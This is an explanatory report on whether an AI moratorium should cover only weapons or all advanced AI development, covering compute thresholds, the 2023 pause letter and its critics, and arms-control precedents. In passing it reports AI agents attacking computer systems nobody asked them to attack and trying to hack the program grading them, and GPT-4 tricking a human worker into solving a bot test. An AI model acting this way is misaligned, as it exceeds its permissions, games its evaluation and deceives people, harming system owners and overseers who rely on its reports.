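# Should a moratorium on AI cover weapons only, or all advanced AI development?

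## What a moratorium on AI could cover

A moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) is a temporary halt to some activity involving AI. Companies or governments may agree to it, or a government may impose it. It lasts for a set time or until some condition is met. Many people call it a "pause".

People who want a moratorium disagree about how much it should stop. Some want a narrow moratorium, which would halt only the use of AI in weapons and military operations, above all in weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Others want a broad moratorium, which would halt the development of all AI above a certain level of capability, regardless of who builds it or what it is for. Broad proposals target general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI. Many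 supporters of a broad moratorium fear that further development will produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that nobody will be able to control it.

Supporters of a weapons-only moratorium and supporters of a broader one can disagree about the same model. A model that writes a company's software can also help someone break into another company's network. A moratorium on weapons would probably never cover that model, while one on all more capable models would cover its successors, along with much work unrelated to weapons.

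### Moratorium, ban and regulation

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition that would lift it, while regulation lets the activity continue under rules. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026 combines a ban, a moratorium and regulation. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with no expiry. It would also pause "advanced AI development", but only until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules, which makes this part a moratorium. Developers could then resume work under the agency's review, which is regulation. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

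A proposal's label does not always match its content. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. Under their wording, which Sanders quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the prohibition would be lifted once there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. Because it could be lifted, the proposal is a moratorium, though the conditions for ending it are very demanding.

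Arms-control diplomats use "moratorium" in a weaker sense. Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in a 2024 commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, defines it as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. It binds only the state that declares it, and only politically, and that state can revoke it at any time. The American halt on testing missiles against satellites is an example. Such declarations rarely include any means of verification, and Cleobury grants that adversaries who distrust each other may not believe them. Even so, they can be a step towards a treaty, as Cleobury says national halts on nuclear testing were for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.

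### The choices that define a halt

A moratorium could cover a use of AI, such as letting a machine decide whom to attack, or a type of system, such as superintelligence. It could also cover training runs, the long computations that produce new models. The March 2023 open letter, for instance, called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A moratorium could also cover lines of research. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would restrict work on making general-purpose AI more capable. It would also restrict work on spreading a training run across many sites, because that would help people evade the limits.

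Some proposals would instead restrict the inputs to AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a plan to pause worldwide production of new AI chips. The bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. Companies could keep training models in existing data centres, so the bill would slow growth in computing capacity without stopping any particular model.

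A moratorium could bind one company, one country or many countries. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023), an essay for an online debate about pausing AI, argues that a halt by one company or country alone is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. Manheim therefore considers only an agreement among many countries that also covers international corporations. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

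Proposed durations range from the letter's six months to two decades, under a treaty to prevent superintelligence that *Technical Requirements* also covers. Much less thought has gone into what should end the halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Where they address termination, they mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

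Finke compares several ways to end a moratorium. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it isn't tied to whether the danger has passed, and developers can spend the waiting time preparing to race. A condition based on preparedness, such as progress in safety research or in society's defences against cyberattacks, follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to judge when the world is prepared enough. Finke recommends putting the restrictions in force first and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could add two years or let the agreement lapse. A state could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke takes this figure from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because signatories would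 need at least that long to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

The data centre bill sets stricter conditions for ending its moratorium. Congress would have to pass laws on product approval, workers' share of the gains and the effects of data centres, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. If Congress did nothing, the moratorium would continue indefinitely.

### Three meanings of "weaponisation"

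Weaponisation means making or adapting AI to cause harm as part of a weapon, a military operation or an attack. People who say they oppose it may object to quite different things.

The most familiar candidate for a moratorium is AI inside the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such weapons have existed for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar. AI lets them do more. One Ukrainian company sells a module that keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. More ambitiously, aircraft makers are developing uncrewed fighters that would accompany a human pilot and work out for themselves how to carry out a mission.

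Armed forces also use general-purpose models, sometimes for work that may have little to do with weapons. The general difficulty, as Cleobury puts it, is that AI is "an enabler, not a weapon." Vendors offer militaries language models for writing briefings and drafting reports. A lot of specialised software falls between these office tools and missiles. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people by how likely they are to pose a threat and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. Israel says that a human must approve every strike. On that account Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, although it may have more influence over who dies than many autonomous weapons do.

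The remaining meaning is non-military misuse. Anyone, including a criminal group or a lone individual, might use AI to help make a pathogen or break into a computer network, even if the model's developer built it for something else. Some of this is already illegal. Manheim notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing new chemical weapons and that the Biological Weapons Convention obliges states to prevent anyone from developing biological ones, but that nobody can currently monitor whether people use AI to develop either.

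A narrow moratorium usually means a halt on AI inside weapons, mostly autonomous weapon systems. In a typical proposal, Cleobury suggests that if international talks fail, states could each declare a moratorium on developing weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. This would not cover chatbots used by generals or hackers. The superintelligence bill, a broader proposal, would address misuse by hackers and bioterrorists. Roll Call reports that it would also ban AI systems with certain "precursor" abilities, including the ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

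### What a broad moratorium leaves alone

A broad moratorium would still allow some AI work, so the shorthand people sometimes use for it, a halt on "all AI" or "all capabilities", is rather misleading. According to Manheim, a pause would leave current systems in use. Academics could continue research with current models, and safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. Developers could also release new systems if they reasonably showed that the risk was low, though Manheim admits that it is unclear how they would show this.

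Manheim starts with systems that a pause would plainly cover, such as a self-driving system that targets pedestrians or a model for developing chemical weapons, but declines to dictate where the line should fall. For everything else, the essay proposes standards that sort future models into three groups. Governments would ban unacceptable models, high-risk models would need approval, and developers could deploy low-risk models without it. Larger models deserve extra caution because their abilities can jump unpredictably. The halt on each dangerous type would have no set end date, but the experts who help run the system could relax the rules for a type once they agreed it was safe.

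Manheim did not support any concrete pause proposed in 2023. None had clear criteria, enough willing participants or a workable way to monitor compliance. Manheim instead called for national laws that, from 2025, would forbid anyone to train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it.

Later proposals make similar exemptions. *The Closing Window* proposes letting people keep running existing AI systems, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Casar told reporters that the superintelligence bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill's text is less clear. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and the new agency would supervise the destruction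 of superintelligence. A strict regulator might apply that definition to a model that people already use.

### Training compute

A broad moratorium that spares most AI needs a way to identify the systems it covers. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is a count, not a speed, but the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mistakenly defines it as operations "per second".

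For language models there is a rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that it learns from. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains why training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more.

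A moratorium could ban training above a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act already uses compute thresholds, but crossing them brings obligations for the developer and does not prohibit training. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and heavier duties start at 10^25. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the lower threshold.

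Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times too high and wrongly place the model above the EU's upper threshold.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger complication. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems and the training program rewards the good attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this stage separately, because generating the attempts and comparing them with a reference model both use compute on top of the training itself. By its estimate, each token uses about 10 operations per parameter instead of 6. A treaty that counted only pretraining text would miss the compute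 used in reinforcement learning.

### Lines that are too narrow or too wide

A moratorium's line is too narrow if it misses the danger, and too wide if it halts harmless work. It can easily be both.

A halt on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, while one on "military AI" would cover it but also the software that predicts when an aircraft will need repairs. This is why Wood and colleagues want people in the debate to name particular systems instead of talking about "AI".

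Compute thresholds have the same problem. Of the fifteen open models whose compute *ÜberWeb* estimates, ten are above 10^23 FLOP, including one with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A halt at that level would be far too broad. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt all fifteen, but one that high would also exempt small models built for one dangerous task. A commenter on Manheim's essay objected that a pause on frontier language models would do nothing about MegaSyn, a drug-design model that researchers had used to show that AI could propose chemical weapons. Manheim answered that governments need to track compute in both cases. That reply seems weak, because a model like MegaSyn takes so little compute that monitoring for giant training runs would be unlikely to detect it.

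A compute limit also restricts less over time. Finke says that a cap on compute will not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models that fit under it. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), conclude that a treaty has to limit algorithms as well as compute. They would also set the limits low, since nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, even though this would also block some harmless development. Limiting algorithms means limiting research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. *Technical Requirements* lists monitoring of AI researchers' computers among the possible measures.

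A moratorium could set its limit by dangerous abilities instead of compute, covering, for example, any system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Finke thinks such a limit could match the risk better. But nobody has yet specified those levels in a way that would withstand a developer trying to get around them, and Finke prefers a compute limit that the parties can check and later raise.

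## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and how it was received

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a broad moratorium. Its two-page open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model open to the public, earlier that month. The letter did not set a compute limit or list dangerous abilities. Within weeks, it had prompted nearly every argument that people still make for and against a broad moratorium.

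### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

The signatories complained of a race to build systems that nobody, not even their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, and perhaps one day replace humans. They also argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI itself had said might be needed at some point: independent review before developers train new systems, and an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit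 the growth of compute.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard, which is very demanding for a technology whose makers could not explain how it worked.

The letter sets a minimum length for the pause but is unclear about what should end it. Its central sentence says that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable. Taken literally, this condition is open-ended and would almost certainly have taken more than six months to meet. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance measures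 it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Besides the pause, the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, audits and certification, and liability for harm. They also wanted public money for safety research and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. People could support all these measures without supporting a pause, and several critics did support some of them.

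The organisers intended the pause to be small. General AI research would continue, people could keep using existing products, and only a handful of developers were able to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. A footnote lists precedents for holding back a technology, including human cloning. The FAQs add the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

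### Where the line fell

The letter does not define "more powerful". A model might be better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at translation, and the text gives no way to decide whether training that model would break the pause. The organisers wrote in the FAQs that most researchers consider training compute a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example" apply to runs above some threshold. They gave no figure, and it would have been hard to give one because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. A rival planning a large training run would have had to guess the threshold.

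The letter also doesn't say who would verify the pause or how. The obvious way would be to track large pools of computing power, but the letter lists such tracking among the things developers and policymakers still had to build. A pause beginning in spring 2023 would therefore have depended on a few companies keeping their word, when each had good reason to suspect the others.

### Weapons and military laboratories

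The letter never mentions weapons, armed forces or military laboratories. It covers "all AI labs" without exception, so a defence ministry would also have had to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4. But the pause applied only to models above that threshold, so an army could still have adapted GPT-4 to choose targets and continued developing autonomous drones, whose software is far smaller.

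The institute did regard weapons as a problem. Its FAQs list "weaponization" among the harms that AI systems "of any capacity" already cause, and mention its support for arms control on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, the subject of another open letter it had published in 2015. It evidently saw that campaign as separate from the pause. The FAQs blur the two at one point by citing the MegaSyn chemical-weapons experiment as a reason to worry about AI's growing power, although the pause would not have covered a model that small.

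### Critics who thought it aimed at the wrong harms

Some of the first objections came from people whose work the letter cited. Its opening footnote begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, which are systems like GPT-4 that learn from huge quantities of text. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that it drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

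Gebru and colleagues objected partly because talking about AI as a mind that might escape control may lead people to stop blaming the company that built it. They agreed with the letter about watermarks, but also wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. They objected to whose views were being heard, and wrote that artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers, and people traumatized by filtering chatbots' output should have a say, as well as academics and executives. Gebru's co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

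The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went through the letter's fears one at a time in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. On propaganda, they argued that the hard part is getting people to see disinformation, not writing it. They worried more about careless reliance on chatbots. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they pointed to companies that used artists' work without paying and to workers who filtered ChatGPT's toxic content for less than $2 an hour. They countered the fear of losing control over civilisation by pointing to security holes in existing chatbots, which attackers could use to steal personal data or shut down other systems. All of these problems came from models already in use, so a pause on larger ones would not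 have helped.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a halt would not achieve its aim. Nuclear weapons are expensive and few people can make them, whereas language models were quickly getting cheaper and many people knew how to build them. A compressed model in the same class as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system, already ran on a 2020 laptop. The two believed new abilities were coming mainly from connecting models to other software, and less from making them bigger. They preferred regulating each application under product safety and consumer protection law.

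Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement "in the here and now". The institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* extends the complaint to weapons, arguing that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, while a real arms race in military AI is already raising the risk of catastrophic war.

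The organisers replied in the FAQs that people could work on present and future harms at the same time. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the pause would have reduced the present ones. However, the critics' dismissal of loss of control as science fiction is now harder to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them, though they did little damage.

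### A critic who wanted far more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for about two decades, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it".

He argued that humanity would get only one attempt at building superintelligence safely. People in other fields learn from their failures, but if the first superintelligence is out of control, nobody will be left to learn. He saw no plan for making such a system safe, and he thought progress in AI's abilities was far ahead of progress in controlling it. If anyone applied even the engineering standards for an ordinary bridge, he wrote in TIME, the whole field "would be shut down tomorrow".

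In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide, indefinite halt with no exception for governments or militaries. This would cover military laboratories, which the letter had not mentioned. He also wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Whether this is reasonable depends almost entirely on whether people could recover from the first serious AI failure. If they could not, six months is an arbitrary figure, and extensive coercion might be justified. If AI will fail in small ways first, as cars and aeroplanes did, then risking nuclear war to stop a training run is indefensible. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, shared Yudkowsky's fears but not his verdict on the letter, and signed it.

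### Critics who thought it vague or unworkable

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

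Together, these statements cover the whole six months the letter had called for. OpenAI, which had the best model, would have lost little by agreeing to a pause, at least on GPT-5. Google would have lost more, since it was developing its Gemini model to catch up. But OpenAI's schedule was not a pause in the letter's sense, because the company had not committed to it and nobody could check whether it was being followed.

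Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, doubted that anyone could organise a halt. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he told Reuters (quoted in Fortune, 2023). OnMSFT's *Putting a pause on AI won't address the challenges, says Bill Gates* adds that he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to, or why they should. Gates was not a neutral observer, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but the letter does leave his first two questions open. Fortune noted that it was unclear whether the AI projects at Tesla, the car company run by the letter's most famous signatory, Elon Musk, counted as "more powerful".

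Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the longest case against the pause. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, a transcript of their online conversation in April 2023, contains several distinct arguments.

LeCun's main point was that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He called the proposal a "new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's intellectual decline. He argued that a company should withdraw a product that does real harm in a small trial, as with a drug or an aircraft, but that research should continue. However, he also said that OpenAI had stopped doing research and was now developing products, and he allowed that stopping product development was "a question". The pause would have applied mostly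 to companies like OpenAI, so by his own account much of what it would have halted was not the research he wanted to protect.

Both men also thought the danger was far off. LeCun said that nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Ng expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can, might take 30 to 50 years, and he could not see how a six-month pause so early would help. This argument depends on its forecast, which now looks poor. Three and a half years later, Amodei reports that AI's growing ability to build its own successors has made progress drastically faster.

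Ng's practical objection was better. He said that laboratories and countries in fierce competition would not slow down because of a letter, and that a law forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". He preferred more safety research, transparency and auditing, all of which the letter also called for. He also rejected the comparison with Asilomar. Scientists in the 1970s were working with viruses that could plausibly infect people if they escaped, he said, whereas he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape. He added that a pause would delay the improvements a model better than GPT-4 would bring to applications in education and health care.

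### Critics who feared helping rivals

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in early April that the pause would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted companies to meet as soon as possible to agree on guardrails instead.

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 April, Senator Mike Rounds said the greater risk was to pause while America's near-equals leapt ahead, and asked three witnesses whether any competitor would pause too. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, said it would be "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, asked "what is going to be different in five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the security company Shift5, said a pause was not feasible.

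Matheny supported other restrictions on AI. He had just told the committee that large models posed grave risks if people used them to make cyber or biological weapons, and he proposed licensing them. He also favoured American export controls on AI chips, which slow China down without slowing the United States. But he doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement to pause, or that democracies would use the time well.

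Rounds then said that dozens of countries already had some AI in their weapons. He cited the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which he said loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) had attacked without a human order. The witnesses agreed, and Lospinoso added that the United States had to keep investing in autonomous weapons if it wanted to shape the norms for using them. This does not work as an argument against the letter, because the pause would not have affected the munitions Rounds described, which were in use more than two years before GPT-4 came out.

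Two weeks later, Pentagon officials also opposed a pause. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023), "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas." Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) took him to mean countries such as Russia and China. Craig Martell, the department's head of AI, said the country would lose its lead if it paused for six months, although he was also "scared to death" that people would trust chatbots too much. In MeriTalk's *DoD Leaders*, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, head of the department's information systems agency, said it would be a mistake to pause "the research that we're doing".

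The pause would have bound the Pentagon's own researchers only if they were training something more powerful than GPT-4. There is little sign that they were, though Skinner spoke as if the pause would bind them. Martell told the same conference that clean data and a dashboard would meet most of the demand for AI he heard about. Sankar had testified that the military could not run any leading language model on its secret networks, though Palantir had an obvious interest in complaining about that. A pause would have affected the armed forces mainly by delaying the commercial models they hoped to buy.

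In its FAQs, the institute answered the general worry about rivals by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. The first argument is awkward because six months may then also be too short to write and test the safety protocols that the pause was for, and a longer pause would make the rivals matter more. The organisers had a better answer in the letter itself, which called for a pause by "all key actors", so a halt that left out China's leading laboratories would not have been the one they proposed. The objection then comes back to Matheny's point about verification, and the letter proposed no way to verify a pause.

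### Who signed, and why

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Prominent signatories included Bengio, the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators, and a few researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

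The early list of signatories was unreliable. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* recounts that pranksters added LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and that false names came in before staff were ready to check them. It then tightened its checks, but vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and the remaining signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. But PC Gamer also reports that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, which made it easy for critics to treat the letter as Musk's project.

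A signature was also weak evidence that the signatory wanted a pause. For a course paper, *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They admit that the sample is small and biased, and the 37 who answered may well have had more to say about the letter than those who did not.

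Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

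The signatories thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, said the letter gave companies "some cover". Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Their fears included misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Quite a few would have agreed with the letter's critics about which harms mattered most, and at least two wanted to protect research, as did LeCun, who had not signed.

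Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology". He was certain that many countries would adapt these models for war, and that this would set off an arms race. The letter he signed would have delayed the next generation of models for everyone, including armies, but it would not have stopped any country from adapting the current one. Isola, Vardi and an anonymous respondent all raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Only James Koppel, a software researcher, took a position like Yudkowsky's. He thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and said that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

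The number of signatures is uncertain too. Struckman and Kupiec put it at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute claimed only a little over 30,000 that September. The higher figure may include unverified signatures.

### What the polls asked

The American public seemed to like the idea. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The answers were:

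| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 41% |
| Somewhat support | 28% |
| Somewhat oppose | 9% |
| Strongly oppose | 4% |
| Not sure | 18% |

The question mentions a thousand supporters and no opponents, which might have pushed people towards yes. The pollster tested this in a second survey by giving three groups different wordings. Support was 58% with no background, 61% with the supporters' case alone and 60% with both sides. The wording made little difference, and support was lower than in the first poll in all three groups.

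A roundup by AI Impacts, a research group, includes a poll on "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. Legal enforcement may have put some people off, but the rest of the question was also worded differently, and the AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for caution about AI. The roundup also lists the 58% from YouGov's second survey as strong support, with another 22% somewhat in favour. That doesn't match other accounts of the survey and is probably a labelling error.

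None of these questions distinguishes support for a broad moratorium from support for a narrow one. Someone who wanted to stop only autonomous weapons could truthfully say they supported a pause on "some kinds of AI development". Most respondents had probably never considered the matter before being polled.

### After the six months

No laboratory paused, but on 30 May many of the industry's leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman, who had wanted more technical nuance in the March letter, signed a 22-word statement with hardly any. The new statement contained no request to stop any activity, so a company could sign it without changing its plans.

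Governments were more active. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published that September, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, listed hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and a coming summit in Britain. It credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded, and that by this measure he was delighted with it.

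Other signatories were less pleased. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that companies admitted the risks but would not say when or how they might slow down, and that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The psychologist Gary Marcus saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. The EU did pass its AI Act the following year, with the compute thresholds described earlier, but it had been preparing the law since 2021.

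It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT had been spreading for four months when the letter appeared, and politicians would surely have held hearings on AI anyway. The letter did give them a definite proposal to react to, and the reaction in the Senate and at the Pentagon was to reject it. The letter failed to get the pause it demanded, but it came much closer to getting the attention that most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had wanted from it.

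In the September 2026 essay that sets out his own plan for slowing AI down, Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense back then". His reason resembles Sankar's question to the Senate about what anyone would have done with the extra time. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

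Amodei ran one of the companies that the signatories asked to stop, and he may underrate the models of the time. The institute's FAQs mention that testers had prompted GPT-4 to trick a human worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. But he is probably right that safety researchers would have learned far less from a pause in 2023 than they could from one now. That reasoning applies less well to the regulators, auditors and system for tracking computing power that the signatories also wanted, because nobody needed more capable models to start building those. Amodei's own plan relies on outsiders who can check what the companies are doing, and the companies could have begun letting them in three years earlier.

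## Earlier choices between banning a weapon and restricting a technology

Matheny told the Senate in 2023 that an international pause on AI would be close to impossible to verify. Governments had already faced this problem with uranium, lasers and viruses, which all have peaceful uses. They could ban only the weapon or restrict the underlying technology, which was more intrusive and also stopped some harmless work.

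### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Almost every technology is dual-use, meaning it has both military and civilian applications, so dual use alone can't explain why arms control works for some weapons and fails for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), international security scholars Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difference depends on two properties, which they call distinguishability and integration.

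The parties to an agreement need to see enough of each other's activities to detect cheating, but anything they show an inspector might help an enemy. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes how this trade-off affected the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The negotiators could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, so they discussed on-site inspections, which would also be opportunities to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The negotiators did not settle this or several other differences, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

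Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties, such as size and shape. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a germ grown for a weapon can be identical to one grown for medical research.
- The development process. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station and for a bomb.
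- Doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how armed forces keep and use the technology. Nuclear missiles in underground silos look nothing like space rockets on an open launch pad.
- Speed of conversion, or how long a state would need to turn the civilian version into a weapon.

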